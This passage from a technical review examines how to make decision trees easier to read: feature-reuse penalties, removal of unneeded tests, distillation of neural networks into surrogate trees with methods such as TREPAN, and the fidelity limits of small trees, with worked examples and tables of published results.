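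At the other extreme, k averaged 0.98 on the bands dataset, and the misclassification rate stayed at 0.33. With a penalty that high, most branches can use only the feature tested at the root. On data like these, limiting explanations to a single feature adds almost nothing to the misclassification rate.

Goldstein and Buja describe the overall result as a "free lunch" of sorts. They use 170 comparisons to show that the penalties raise the error only slightly, but their only evidence that the trees are easier to read is the trees they print, since none of their tables includes the number of features on a branch. For predicting the quality scores of red wines, the unpenalised tree uses up to six features on a branch, while the tree with the recency penalty uses only alcohol and sulphates. The penalty raised the error on new data by 1.8% on average.

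They summarise the lower part of that tree as an increasing relationship between alcohol and quality. This is roughly right, but the prediction falls twice as alcohol rises. From the lowest range of alcohol to the highest, the seven predictions are 5.27, 5.19, 5.32, 5.24, 5.52, 5.56 and 5.63. A reader's summary can therefore leave out detail even when the tree uses only one feature.

### SER-DT compared with CART

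Souza and colleagues did count features. They compared SER-DT with CART on 20 classification datasets, using 70% of each for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random divisions. Both algorithms stopped at a depth of six, and SER-DT used the factor F = 0.97 to favour familiar features. Here are the averages, along with the seven datasets where the accuracies differed by more than one percentage point:

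| Dataset | Accuracy, SER-DT | Accuracy, CART | Average explanation size, SER-DT | Average explanation size, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 44.9% | 47.9% | 3.34 | 5.50 |
| Collins | 13.2% | 15.6% | 2.13 | 4.76 |
| Poker hand | 52.9% | 55.0% | 1.80 | 4.30 |
| Avila | 61.5% | 63.2% | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Pen digits | 88.6% | 86.9% | 4.76 | 5.31 |
| OBS network | 91.7% | 89.5% | 3.48 | 4.26 |
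| Sensorless | 87.4% | 80.1% | 2.94 | 4.03 |
| Mean of all 20 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 2.93 | 3.97 |

SER-DT's average explanation is 26% shorter than CART's, with no loss in mean accuracy. But the tie in accuracy depends on one dataset, Sensorless, where SER-DT gained 7.3 points. Over the other 19 datasets, SER-DT averages 82.0% and CART 82.3%, still a small difference.

SER-DT reduced the average explanation size by at least 25% on nine datasets, including all four on which it lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. On four of the other five, its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the accuracy of the tree grown without penalties. The best result was on a dataset of credit card defaults, where the average explanation shrank from 4.29 features to 1.45 and accuracy went from 81.9% to 82.0%. Users can't tell in advance whether the penalties will noticeably reduce accuracy on their dataset, but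 they can find out by growing one tree with the penalties and one without.

The longest explanations shrank less. The worst-case explanation size fell from 5.19 to 4.69 on average, or about 10%. On the credit card data it was still 4.5, so some applicants would get a much longer explanation than average.

SER-DT also favours balanced tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of favouring features already used. When Souza and colleagues varied F alone, average accuracy rose slowly and explanation size rose quickly as F approached 1. This suggests that a mild preference for features already used accounts for part of the reduction in explanation size.

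They give an example from Sensorless, with trees limited to a depth of four. In each tree they picked the leaf that covers the most training examples, about 11,500 in both cases, and both leaves predict the same class. CART's explanation gives a range for feature D11, a lower limit for D9 and an upper limit for D10, while SER-DT's gives only a range for D11, between −0.01 and 0.03.

### Do fewer features help readers?

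The shorter of those two rules is easier to read, but it is less clear how much a reader gains from a whole tree with fewer features per branch, especially if the tree is as deep as before.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people, including novices and experts in data mining, 98 questions about decision trees. One type of task was to classify a case using a tree on the screen. Piltaver and colleagues recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct and how difficult the participant found the question. They also asked participants to rate trees and to compare them in pairs.

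They varied the number of leaves from 3 to 11, the number of children per node from 2 to 4, and the question depth from 1 to 7. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer the question. It mattered most, more than the size of the tree. A large tree can be easy to use if the questions people ask lead to leaves near the top.

The study did not vary the number of different features on a branch. This number usually increases with depth, because a branch with two tests can have at most two features and a branch with seven can have seven. Deep questions may therefore be harder partly because there are more features to keep in mind and partly because there are more tests to follow. The published design doesn't separate the two effects.

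The distinction matters for penalised trees because they can be deep and still use few features. Goldstein and Buja give an extreme example, a tree for the Pima data built with the recency penalty and a one-sided criterion. It misclassifies 25% of the training data, the same as the unpenalised tree, but uses one feature, plasma glucose, instead of seven. Its explanation size is 1 everywhere, yet a reader who follows its longest branch down the diagram has to make 12 comparisons. Those tests can be merged into the rule that glucose is between 80.5 and 89.5, which takes only two comparisons to check.

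The benefit of the penalty probably depends on how one presents the tree. If readers see only the merged rule for their own case, the number of features determines most of its length. If they see the diagram, Piltaver and colleagues' result suggests that depth matters a great deal. Neither of Goldstein and Buja's penalties limits depth directly. Souza and colleagues report that SER-DT also reduces average depth but has a maximum depth similar to CART's.

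Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Johan Huysmans and colleagues varied how a model was presented, rather than how many features it used. They compared decision trees with decision tables and lists of rules. Participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues measured speed, accuracy and confidence, and the results favoured decision tables. All the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, so the ranking may not hold for people who use trees regularly.

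Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, trained people to classify cases using rules from a decision tree. They looked for the best subset of rules to teach, since more rules convey more knowledge but can overload the learner. Their work concerns the number of branches a person has to learn, whereas the new-feature penalty affects the length of each branch.

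Recent studies have paid more attention to which features an explanation contains. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants had to notice when a digital assistant gave bad directions. One type of explanation was a decision tree with the relevant branch highlighted. Participants were supposed to follow the advice if the branch tested only the route and the obstacles on it, and ignore it if the branch also tested rush-hour traffic, which was irrelevant. The extra feature was therefore the most useful part of the explanation, and a tree that left it out to save space would have hidden the error.

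In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) had people rate features by whether they would understand a loan decision justified with them. Choosing features for understandability had some measurable effect on the quality of the explanations. Rossberg leaves the effect of the number of specialised terms to future work. The new-feature penalty is the same k for every feature, whether it is a person's age or a technical ratio few applicants would recognise, so it may keep a branch short by reusing a feature that the reader doesn't understand.

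None of these studies varied explanation size while keeping depth constant. A more direct experiment would compare branches of equal length, say four tests, some testing one feature four times and others testing four features once each. It would also need to show some participants the full diagram and others the merged rule. For now, the claim that fewer features per branch make a tree easier to read rests on examples and on the plausible idea that people can keep only a few things in mind.

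### Tests that a branch does not need

One can also shorten explanations after a tree is finished, without any penalty, by removing tests that a branch doesn't need, such as the test on missed payments in the earlier loan tree. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example that translates into an invented lending rule. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a job and savings, or both a guarantor and collateral. This tree applies the rule exactly:

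```
Job?
  yes: Savings?
         yes: approve
         no:  Guarantor?
                yes: Collateral?
                       yes: approve
                       no:  reject
                no:  reject
  no:  Guarantor?
         yes: Collateral?
                yes: approve
                no:  reject
         no:  reject
```

For an applicant with a job, no savings, a guarantor and collateral, the tree's branch gives the explanation "job, no savings, guarantor and collateral, so approve". The guarantor and collateral are enough for approval, but the tree tests the other two features first because they matter for other applicants. The explanation is too long, and it is misleading because it suggests that having no savings helped.

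To remove the unneeded tests, one goes through the features on the branch and asks of each whether the output could change if that feature took any value while the remaining conditions still held:

1. Without the condition on collateral, the applicant could reach a branch that ends in "reject", so the condition stays.
2. The same is true of the guarantor.
3. Without the condition on savings, every branch that ends in "reject" still requires a missing guarantor or missing collateral. The applicant can't reach any of them, so the condition goes.
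4. With savings already gone, the condition on the job can go too, for the same reason.

Two of the four features remain. The result may depend on the order in which one considers the features. No remaining feature can be removed, but a shorter explanation may exist. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard, while the procedure above takes polynomial time. When Izza and colleagues ran experiments with a commercial program called Interpretable AI, growing a tree took 70 seconds on average and removing the unneeded tests took 0.06 seconds.

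A better tree-growing algorithm can't always avoid the problem. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves this with a function of m yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a 1 settles the output, and a 0 leaves the same function of the remaining features. The last branch that outputs 1 therefore tests all m features, although the final feature's value is enough to determine the output. The new-feature penalty doesn't help here, because ending branches early would make some outputs wrong.

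Unneeded tests are common. In the 2020 experiments, 32% of the branches in trees from Interpretable AI with a maximum depth of six had at least one. The figure was 47% for the deeper trees from a program called ITI. The 2022 paper also examines 24 trees printed in textbooks and articles, and each has at least one branch with an unneeded test. In the first example tree of the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four branches have one. Izza and colleagues conclude that if being interpretable means giving short explanations, decision trees are not interpretable as they stand.

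The typical effect on length is weaker than that conclusion implies. Multiplying the share of affected branches by the share of tests removed from them, and averaging over the 30 datasets reported in 2020, gives explanations about 9% shorter for Interpretable AI and 15% shorter for ITI. SER-DT's explanations were 26% shorter than CART's. The comparison is rough because the datasets and algorithms differ, and Souza and colleagues weight branches by the number of examples that reach them. Still, it suggests that in trees of moderate depth, removing unneeded tests shortens explanations less than favouring familiar features does.

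The reductions look larger in very deep trees. Izza and colleagues report a branch of 16 tests, in a tree for census data, that reduces to 8 features. But that dataset has only 12 features, so part of the reduction comes from merging repeated tests on the same feature, and explanation size already excludes those repeats.

Removing tests has a clear advantage over a penalty because it doesn't change any of the tree's outputs, so a surrogate tree keeps the same fidelity. The shorter rule always gives the tree's output for the inputs it covers, but the network's output may differ from the tree's on some of them, including ones the original branch did not cover.

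The procedure can remove more conditions if we specify which inputs are impossible. Suppose each applicant has only one occupation, each occupation is a separate yes-or-no feature, and a branch tests that an applicant is a nurse and is not a teacher. The second condition follows from the first, but the procedure may keep it because it also allows for applicants who are both. Izza and colleagues describe a version that accepts such constraints and still runs in polynomial time. This partly makes up for the new-feature penalty's poor handling of such features.

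However, the procedure removes whole features and doesn't widen ranges. In the one-feature Pima tree, every leaf below a glucose level of 143.5 predicts no diabetes, and every leaf above that level predicts diabetes. A single test would give the same classifications as the tree's 15, but the procedure would still explain a patient's result with a narrow range such as 80.5 to 89.5. Merging neighbouring leaves that predict the same class, as Souza and colleagues do, would reduce the 15 tests to three. The narrow ranges are worth keeping only if the reader wants to know the risk of diabetes, which rises from about 5% in the lowest-risk leaf to 87% in the highest-risk leaf.

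One can also combine the two approaches by growing a penalised tree and then removing the tests its branches don't need. Souza and colleagues counted every feature on a branch, needed or not, for both SER-DT and CART. Removing unneeded tests might have eliminated some of CART's extra features, in which case the advantage of favouring familiar features is smaller than it appears in the table. Counting again after removing these tests from both sets of trees would show how much of the advantage remains.

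## How is a network distilled into a tree, and how closely do the two agree?

A tree distilled from a network can agree with it closely. In experiments from 1995, trees with at most 15 tests gave the same answer as small networks on 86% to 96% of test inputs, depending on the dataset. The penalty Goldstein and Buja proposed is easy to add to distillation but harder to justify there than on noisy data.

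### The procedure

Distillation takes four steps:

1. Choose the inputs. The simplest choice is the data that trained the network, but one can also generate new inputs.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output, either a class or a probability.
3. Grow a tree on the recorded outputs, with CART or another algorithm.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in growing the tree.

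The simplest method labels existing data with the network's predicted classes and fits a CART tree to those labels. One demonstration in *ReasonX* uses a tree of depth three as a surrogate for XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees. The XGBoost model predicts whether people in census data earn more than $50,000 a year. The surrogate has at most eight leaves and agreed with the model on 92.1% of held-out inputs. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn less than the threshold, so a tree that always predicted the lower income would also agree with the model on most inputs. Deeper trees can agree more often, but their rules are more complex.

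Whether step 2 uses classes or probabilities affects which splits the tree makes. Suppose a network gives four applicants, in order of rising debt, default probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, the labels are "repay", "repay", "default" and "default". A tree fitted to these labels splits between the second and third applicants and matches all four.

When a tree is fitted to the probabilities, each split is chosen to reduce their variance. Splitting in the middle reduces it by 0.0625, but separating the first applicant from the other three reduces it by 0.0675. After that split, the tree predicts 0.65 for all three, which gives the second applicant the wrong label. With more splits, the tree can also distinguish 0.55 from 0.95, which have the same label. Labels are the better target for explaining decisions, while probabilities are better for explaining how close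 a case was.

Step 4 needs fresh inputs because a large tree can match a network on every input used to grow it and still disagree elsewhere. The estimate also needs enough of them. If the true fidelity is F, a sample of n inputs estimates it with a standard error of

√( F(1 − F) / n ).

For a fidelity F of 0.95, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 100 inputs and 0.2 points with 10,000. Large samples are easy to obtain by generating inputs, but fidelity is then measured on the generator's distribution, which may differ from that of the inputs the network receives in practice.

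### TREPAN

Fewer training examples reach each node as a tree grows deeper. If 303 patients divide evenly at every test, a node four tests below the root has about 19 of them, too few to choose a split reliably. TREPAN, the algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids this problem by generating more inputs at each node, so that it has at least 1,000, real and generated, before it chooses a split.

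Each input TREPAN generates must satisfy the tests on the branch so far. If a branch requires debt above 40% of income and fewer than two missed payments, TREPAN draws those two features within the limits and all the others without limits. It draws each value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, using frequencies for categories and a smoothed curve for numbers. The network then labels the input. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can produce impossible combinations, such as an applicant aged 19 who has spent 30 years in the same job.

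CART usually finishes one part of a tree before it starts on the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the largest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree currently matches the network. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and get the wrong output. For example, a node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02, and a node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second one first. Added up over all the leaves, the scores equal the tree's total disagreement with the network. This ordering makes good use of a limited number of tests, but a node that only 1% of inputs reach can never score above 0.01, even if the tree is wrong about all of them.

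TREPAN can use m-of-n tests, which have n conditions and pass if at least m of them hold. For example, a 2-of-3 test could pass if at least two of these apply: debt above 40% of income, a missed payment, less than five years in current job. An ordinary tree needs five tests to express the same rule. M-of-n tests suit networks because a unit that adds up yes-or-no features with equal weights and compares the sum with a threshold computes exactly this kind of function.

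To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that has the highest gain ratio, which is the fall in entropy divided by the entropy of the split's proportions. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, to improve the ratio. The search is greedy, so it can miss a better combination.

TREPAN's m-of-n tests fit poorly with a penalty on new features. A single 2-of-5 test can add five features to an explanation. Craven and Shavlik counted an m-of-n test as n symbols, and by that count their trees averaged between 21 and 36 symbols, although they had only 9 to 12 tests. TREPAN also does not let a branch use the same feature in two tests that can each pass in more than one way, because that would make it hard to generate inputs that satisfy the whole branch. Goldstein and Buja's penalty, by contrast, favors trees that reuse a few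 features.

TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all the node's inputs belong to one class. It generates inputs until the probability that the most common class has a share below 1 − ε is less than δ, where ε and δ are both 0.05. By an exact binomial calculation, 59 inputs in a row with the same label would be enough, because a class with a 95% share produces such a run less than 5% of the time. A leaf can therefore still contain a few percent of inputs that the network labels differently. Users can also limit the number of tests, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15.

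They tried TREPAN on networks for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees on the true answers with an algorithm called C4.5. The last column of this table is a calculation from their figures:

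| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network errors that TREPAN's tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

On all four tasks, the trees distilled from the network's outputs were more accurate than the C4.5 trees, which learned from the true answers. The difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. The distilled trees probably did better in part because TREPAN could generate as many examples as it needed.

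The last column follows because, with two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. On the promoters, they disagree on 14.3% of inputs, and the network's accuracy is 3.0 points higher, so only the network is right on 8.65% of inputs and only the tree is right on 5.65%. Since the network is wrong on 9.4% of inputs, the tree repeats fewer than half of its errors. Someone using this tree to investigate the network's mistakes would miss most of them, even though the tree matches the network on almost 86% of inputs.

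The networks were small by current standards. Each had a single layer of at most 40 hidden units, and the selection procedure could choose a linear classifier with no hidden units. The trees had 9 to 12 tests on average, below the limit of 15, so the stopping rule must have ended the growth of at least some of them. The limit on tree size therefore does not fully explain the remaining disagreement between the trees and the networks. One possible reason for it is that TREPAN judged its leaves partly on generated inputs, while Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real ones.

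### Generating more realistic queries

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, also generate inputs at each node, but draw them from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. Each component describes a cluster of similar inputs and has its own mean and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a component, so any correlation between them comes from differences between the clusters.

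At a node, the tests on the branch reduce to a lower limit s and an upper limit t for each feature (either may be infinite). The algorithm gives component j the weight

φⱼ · Π [ Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) ],

where φⱼ is the component's share of the data, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are its mean and standard deviation for feature i, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The product runs over all the features and equals the probability that an input from the component satisfies the branch. The algorithm picks a component in proportion to these weights, then draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the limits.

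Suppose half of the applicants belong to a younger cluster with an average income of $30,000, and half to an older cluster with an average of $60,000, both with a standard deviation of $10,000. At a node that requires an income above $50,000, the clusters' weights are 0.5 × 0.023 and 0.5 × 0.841, so about 97% of the generated applicants come from the older cluster and have ages typical of it. TREPAN would draw ages from the whole population, so about half of its high earners would have ages typical of the younger cluster.

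Leo Breiman and Nong Shang had used generated data to build "born-again trees" in 1996, but they drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, getting 1,000 usable inputs this way takes about a million draws. Drawing inputs from inside the node's limits avoids generating so many that have to be discarded.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, a longer version of the work, proves that the extracted tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", the tree the algorithm would grow with unlimited queries. For any ε and δ above zero, some number of queries per node makes the two trees agree on at least 1 − ε of inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the inputs have a bounded, continuous density on a bounded region and that every node has a single best split. The theorem covers only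 agreement between the two trees, so a small tree may still imitate the network badly however many queries the algorithm makes.

The table below compares the fidelity of trees extracted from neural networks with that of CART trees fitted to the same networks' outputs on the training data alone. The wine figures come from the 2017 version, which limited trees to 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves). The others come from the longer version.

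| Dataset | Measure | With generated queries | CART, training inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Car fuel economy | squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The generated queries helped on every dataset, but usually not by much, and the plain procedure already gave most of the agreement. The largest improvement in F1 was 0.033, on the dermatology data, and the squared error fell by 8% and 16% on the two numerical tasks. The longer version also varied the size of the trees for two other models, a random forest that predicts diabetes and a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Trees built with the generated queries had higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees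 at every size.

Extracted trees also helped find faults. Networks trained on different random divisions of the wine data fell into two groups, with F1 scores against the true answers of at least 0.955 in one and at most 0.741 in the other. Bastani and colleagues found that, in the top three levels of the extracted trees, the feature "chlorides" appeared almost exclusively in trees from the poorly performing networks. A developer could start by investigating that feature, though the pattern doesn't prove that chlorides caused the poor performance.

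In a more controlled test, random forests had to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and one of their features, the time until it returned, revealed the answer. Extracted trees with only three tests included this feature in all ten repetitions. A weaker influence was harder to detect. When forests predicted student grades, seven of ten extracted trees used gender. In those seven cases, changing the gender changed the forest's prediction by 0.49 points out of 20 on average. In the other three it still changed the prediction by 0.25 points, which a reader could not have learned from the tree.

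### Adding the penalty

Goldstein and Buja's penalty changes only step 3 of the procedure, where the scaled gains now come from the network's outputs. The penalty still works when the most promising node is grown first, because TREPAN's formula chooses the node and the penalty affects only how that node is split. Bastani and colleagues weight impurity by the probability of reaching a node. Dividing the gain by the node's impurity cancels this probability, so k has the same meaning as before.

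To choose k, one can keep Goldstein and Buja's rule and use disagreement with the network as the loss. They computed the loss on the training data, but if the unpenalised tree is large enough to match the network on every training query, its loss is zero, and the penalised tree must also match the network on every training query to satisfy the rule. It makes more sense to compute the loss on a second set of queries and report the final fidelity on a third, because the best k on the second set may have done well partly by luck. Running extra queries through the network usually takes little compute.

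The same c is stricter for a network than for noisy data. Suppose the data are so noisy that every possible model has an error rate of at least 20%, and the unpenalised tree has 25%. With c = 0.10, the penalised tree may have an error rate of up to 27.5%, so the avoidable error may rise from 5 percentage points to 7.5, an increase of half. A network's outputs contain no such noise, so all of the tree's error is avoidable and may rise by only a tenth. The rule will therefore probably choose smaller penalties for a network, and shorten explanations less, than it does for noisy data.

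The rule also allows the largest drop in fidelity for trees that already imitate the network badly. A tree with 85.7% fidelity, like the promoter tree, could fall to 84.3%, while one with 95.9%, like TREPAN's for voting, could fall only to 95.5%. A user who needs a certain level of fidelity could instead set that level as a minimum and take the largest k that meets it.

None of the distillation experiments in this section used a penalty on new features. They show how well unpenalised trees imitate networks and other models, but how much worse the trees would do with the penalty can only be inferred.

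### Do near-ties survive?

Extra queries weaken the original argument for the penalty, that the choice between splits with similar gains is almost random.

In an example node, the network gives two outputs equally often. Yes-or-no feature A matches the output on 80% of inputs and yes-or-no feature B on 78%, and their mismatches are independent. Their scaled Gini gains are 0.36 and 0.31. B appears better than A in about a third of samples of 100 inputs, but in only about one in 4,000 samples of 10,000 inputs.

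Now suppose that the branch has already used a numerical feature and that B is another threshold on it, while A uses a new feature. With k = 0.1, A's score is 0.26, so the tree uses B. One could defend this choice with 100 inputs, because B might well be the better split. But the tree also uses B with 10,000 inputs, when we know it is worse. This lowers agreement at this node by two percentage points, unless later splits recover them.

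If k shrank as the number of queries grew, it would decide only the cases that the data leave open. With enough queries, it would affect only exact ties, and explanations would be as long as CART's. A fixed penalty on a network's outputs therefore has to be justified on the grounds that a shorter explanation is worth a known loss of fidelity. The same is true of any limit on tree size. On ordinary data a limit also protects against overfitting, but with unlimited queries the main reason for one is readability.

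The original argument still partly applies to the plain version of the procedure, which labels only the training inputs. Nodes deep in the tree hold few of these inputs, so the split that looks best may do so only by chance. But a user who can run the network can generate more inputs and find out which split is better.

In practice, near-ties can remain even after many queries. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* compares trees extracted repeatedly from the random forest that predicts diabetes from 384 features, including diagnoses and medications. Two trees had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes on average with 2,000 queries per node, and at 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, agreement rose only from 22% to 25%.

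Ten times as many queries made the trees more alike, but a third of the nodes still differed. That fraction probably overstates the number of near-ties, because one different test near the root can change every test below it. But it suggests that some candidates were too close to separate reliably even with 20,000 queries. At those nodes, a small penalty would reduce fidelity only slightly.

Correlated features cause another kind of tie, which more queries do not break if they preserve the correlation. Suppose half of the applicants own a car, exactly the same people pay for car insurance, and the network approves car owners and ignores insurance. On real applicants, both features separate the network's outputs perfectly, so each has a scaled gain of 1.

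TREPAN would break this tie because it draws the two features independently. Half of its generated applicants would have a car without insurance or insurance without a car, and the network's output would depend only on the car, so the gain for insurance would fall to zero. But no real applicants have these combinations. On a more complicated problem, the tree might use some of its limited tests to capture the network's behaviour on such unreal applicants and match it less well on real ones.

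The mixture of Gaussians reproduces correlations that come from differences between clusters but not those within a cluster, so it may or may not break a given tie. The choice of queries therefore also determines how often the penalty can shorten an explanation without lowering measured fidelity.

### Recent measurements near a single input

Two recent studies tested trees as local surrogates. Both built on LIME and measured fidelity as R² on the variations of the input that LIME generates.

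Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Tilia*, replaced LIME's linear model with a decision tree. They explained random forests on eight datasets and measured the fit separately for each of 21 classes. The average R² rose from 0.51 with linear models to 0.82 with trees. The largest improvement, from 0.17 to 0.99, was on one class of the iris flower data.

These trees are called shallow, but the algorithm chooses a depth between 2 and 10 by cross-validation. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read, and Tilia summarises each tree as a list of feature importances. The results are good evidence that trees can fit a forest's local behaviour better than a linear model can, but weaker evidence that trees small enough to read can do the same.

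The improvement also depended on how the variations were generated. With CALIME, a version of LIME that takes causal relationships between features into account, trees usually did no better than linear models. On the Pima diabetes data, replacing CALIME's linear model with a tree lowered R² from 0.94 to 0.76. Li and colleagues report that Tilia had the highest fidelity in all 21 classes, but their results contradict this. CALIME's linear model scored higher than the best tree on the diabetes data (0.94 against 0.89) and on a synthetic dataset called fri_c4 (0.89 against 0.84).

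Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran a similar comparison on neural networks with four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. They compared linear models, ordinary trees, and neural decision trees, which replace sharp thresholds with gradual ones. These were the average values of R²:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
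|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Ordinary trees fitted better than linear models on six of the eight datasets and much worse on the other two. Linear models had the same average R², 0.51, in both studies, but trees averaged 0.82 when imitating forests and only 0.60 when imitating networks. This may be because a forest is itself made of trees, which would make it easier for a tree to imitate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used mostly different datasets and may have used trees of different sizes.

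These R² figures are on a different scale from the 86% to 96% agreement for TREPAN, because R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the model's outputs. If a network's probability of default ranges only from 0.90 to 0.92 around some applicant, a tree that always predicts 0.91 gets every label right but has an R² of about zero. A low R² can therefore mean either that the tree is badly wrong or that there was little variation to explain.

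The method of generating variations also affected the results. GLIME, a version of LIME with a different sampling method, still uses a linear model but averaged 0.66 over the same eight datasets, more than the ordinary trees. Some of that advantage may come from a change in the task, if GLIME's variations stay closer to the original input, where a linear model approximates the network better.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also trained networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers. They report that the fit of ordinary trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers, while the R² of linear models often dropped below 0.2 with three or more. Neural decision trees kept a better fit throughout. This suggests that more complex networks are harder to imitate even locally, but the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity. Every network in the main comparison had four hidden layers,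 yet no linear model had an average R² below 0.24. On the diabetes progression data, a linear model accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's outputs near a typical input, so the network was close to linear there. The ordinary tree accounted for only 56%.

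## Why can some networks not be matched by a small tree?

A surrogate tree can have low fidelity because every small tree disagrees with the network on many inputs, or because greedy search fails to find a small tree that matches it. Any network made of piecewise-linear units has an exactly equivalent tree, but that tree is usually very large, and each of its tests combines many features.

### A sloping boundary

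In the experiments on local surrogates, an ordinary tree did much worse than a linear model on the diabetes progression data, where the network was close to linear. Such a tree has trouble with linear functions because it tests one feature at a time. Suppose a network takes two features between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, which a single unit can compute. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is a diagonal across the unit square, but the tree can only divide the square with horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

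To build a staircase with m steps, divide the range of x₁ into m equal columns. In each column, test x₂ once, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. This gives two leaves per column, or 2m in total. The tree is wrong on two small triangles in each column, where the diagonal passes above or below the step. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2m), so its area is 1/(8m²). If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the share of inputs on which tree and network disagree is

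2m · 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m).

| Steps | Leaves | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

With two features in the sum, halving the disagreement takes twice as many leaves. With three, the boundary is a plane, and it takes about four times as many. Goldstein and Buja's requirement that each leaf hold at least 5% of the data would allow at most 20 leaves, so a staircase could not reduce the disagreement below 2.5% even with two features.

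Every branch of the staircase uses at most two features, so the problem can't be detected from explanation size. With 25 steps, one rule is "if x₁ is between 0.40 and 0.44 and x₂ is above 0.58, the output is yes". This rule is short and almost always right, but a reader would need to compare many such rules to notice that the network adds the two features.

The new-feature penalty can't shorten these explanations without a large loss of agreement with the network, because a tree that uses only x₁ matches it on at most 75% of inputs. A moderate penalty would not change the first few splits. CART first splits x₁ at 0.5. In the left half, the best split on x₂ has a scaled gain of 0.46 and the best further split on x₁ has 0.08, so the tree splits on x₂ unless the penalty k is above 0.38.

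### A vote among many features

In the next example, the explanations themselves have to be long. Suppose a lender's network takes 15 yes-or-no warning signs as input and rejects an applicant who has at least eight. One unit can compute this too, by counting the signs that are present and checking whether the count exceeds 7.5.

The answer isn't determined until eight signs are found to be present or eight are found to be absent, so every path to a leaf in an exact tree tests at least eight features. If each branch ends as soon as the answer is determined, the tree has 12,870 leaves. When all combinations of signs are equally likely, the average explanation uses 12.9 features.

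Now limit the tree to three features per branch. The features are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which three it tests. With all three signs present, the network rejects the applicant if at least five of the other 12 are present. Of the 4,096 combinations of those 12 signs, 3,302 meet this condition, so "reject" is right 80.6% of the time. With two of the three present, at least six of the other 12 must be present, and "reject" is right for 2,510 of the 4,096 combinations, or 61.3%. The cases with one sign or none mirror these. All three signs agree in a quarter of cases, so the best possible fidelity is

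¼ · 80.6% + ¾ · 61.3% = 66.1%.

Allowing more features helps slowly:

| Features allowed per branch | Best possible fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 3 | 66.1% |
| 5 | 70.7% |
| 7 | 75.0% |
| 11 | 83.9% |
| 15 | 100% |

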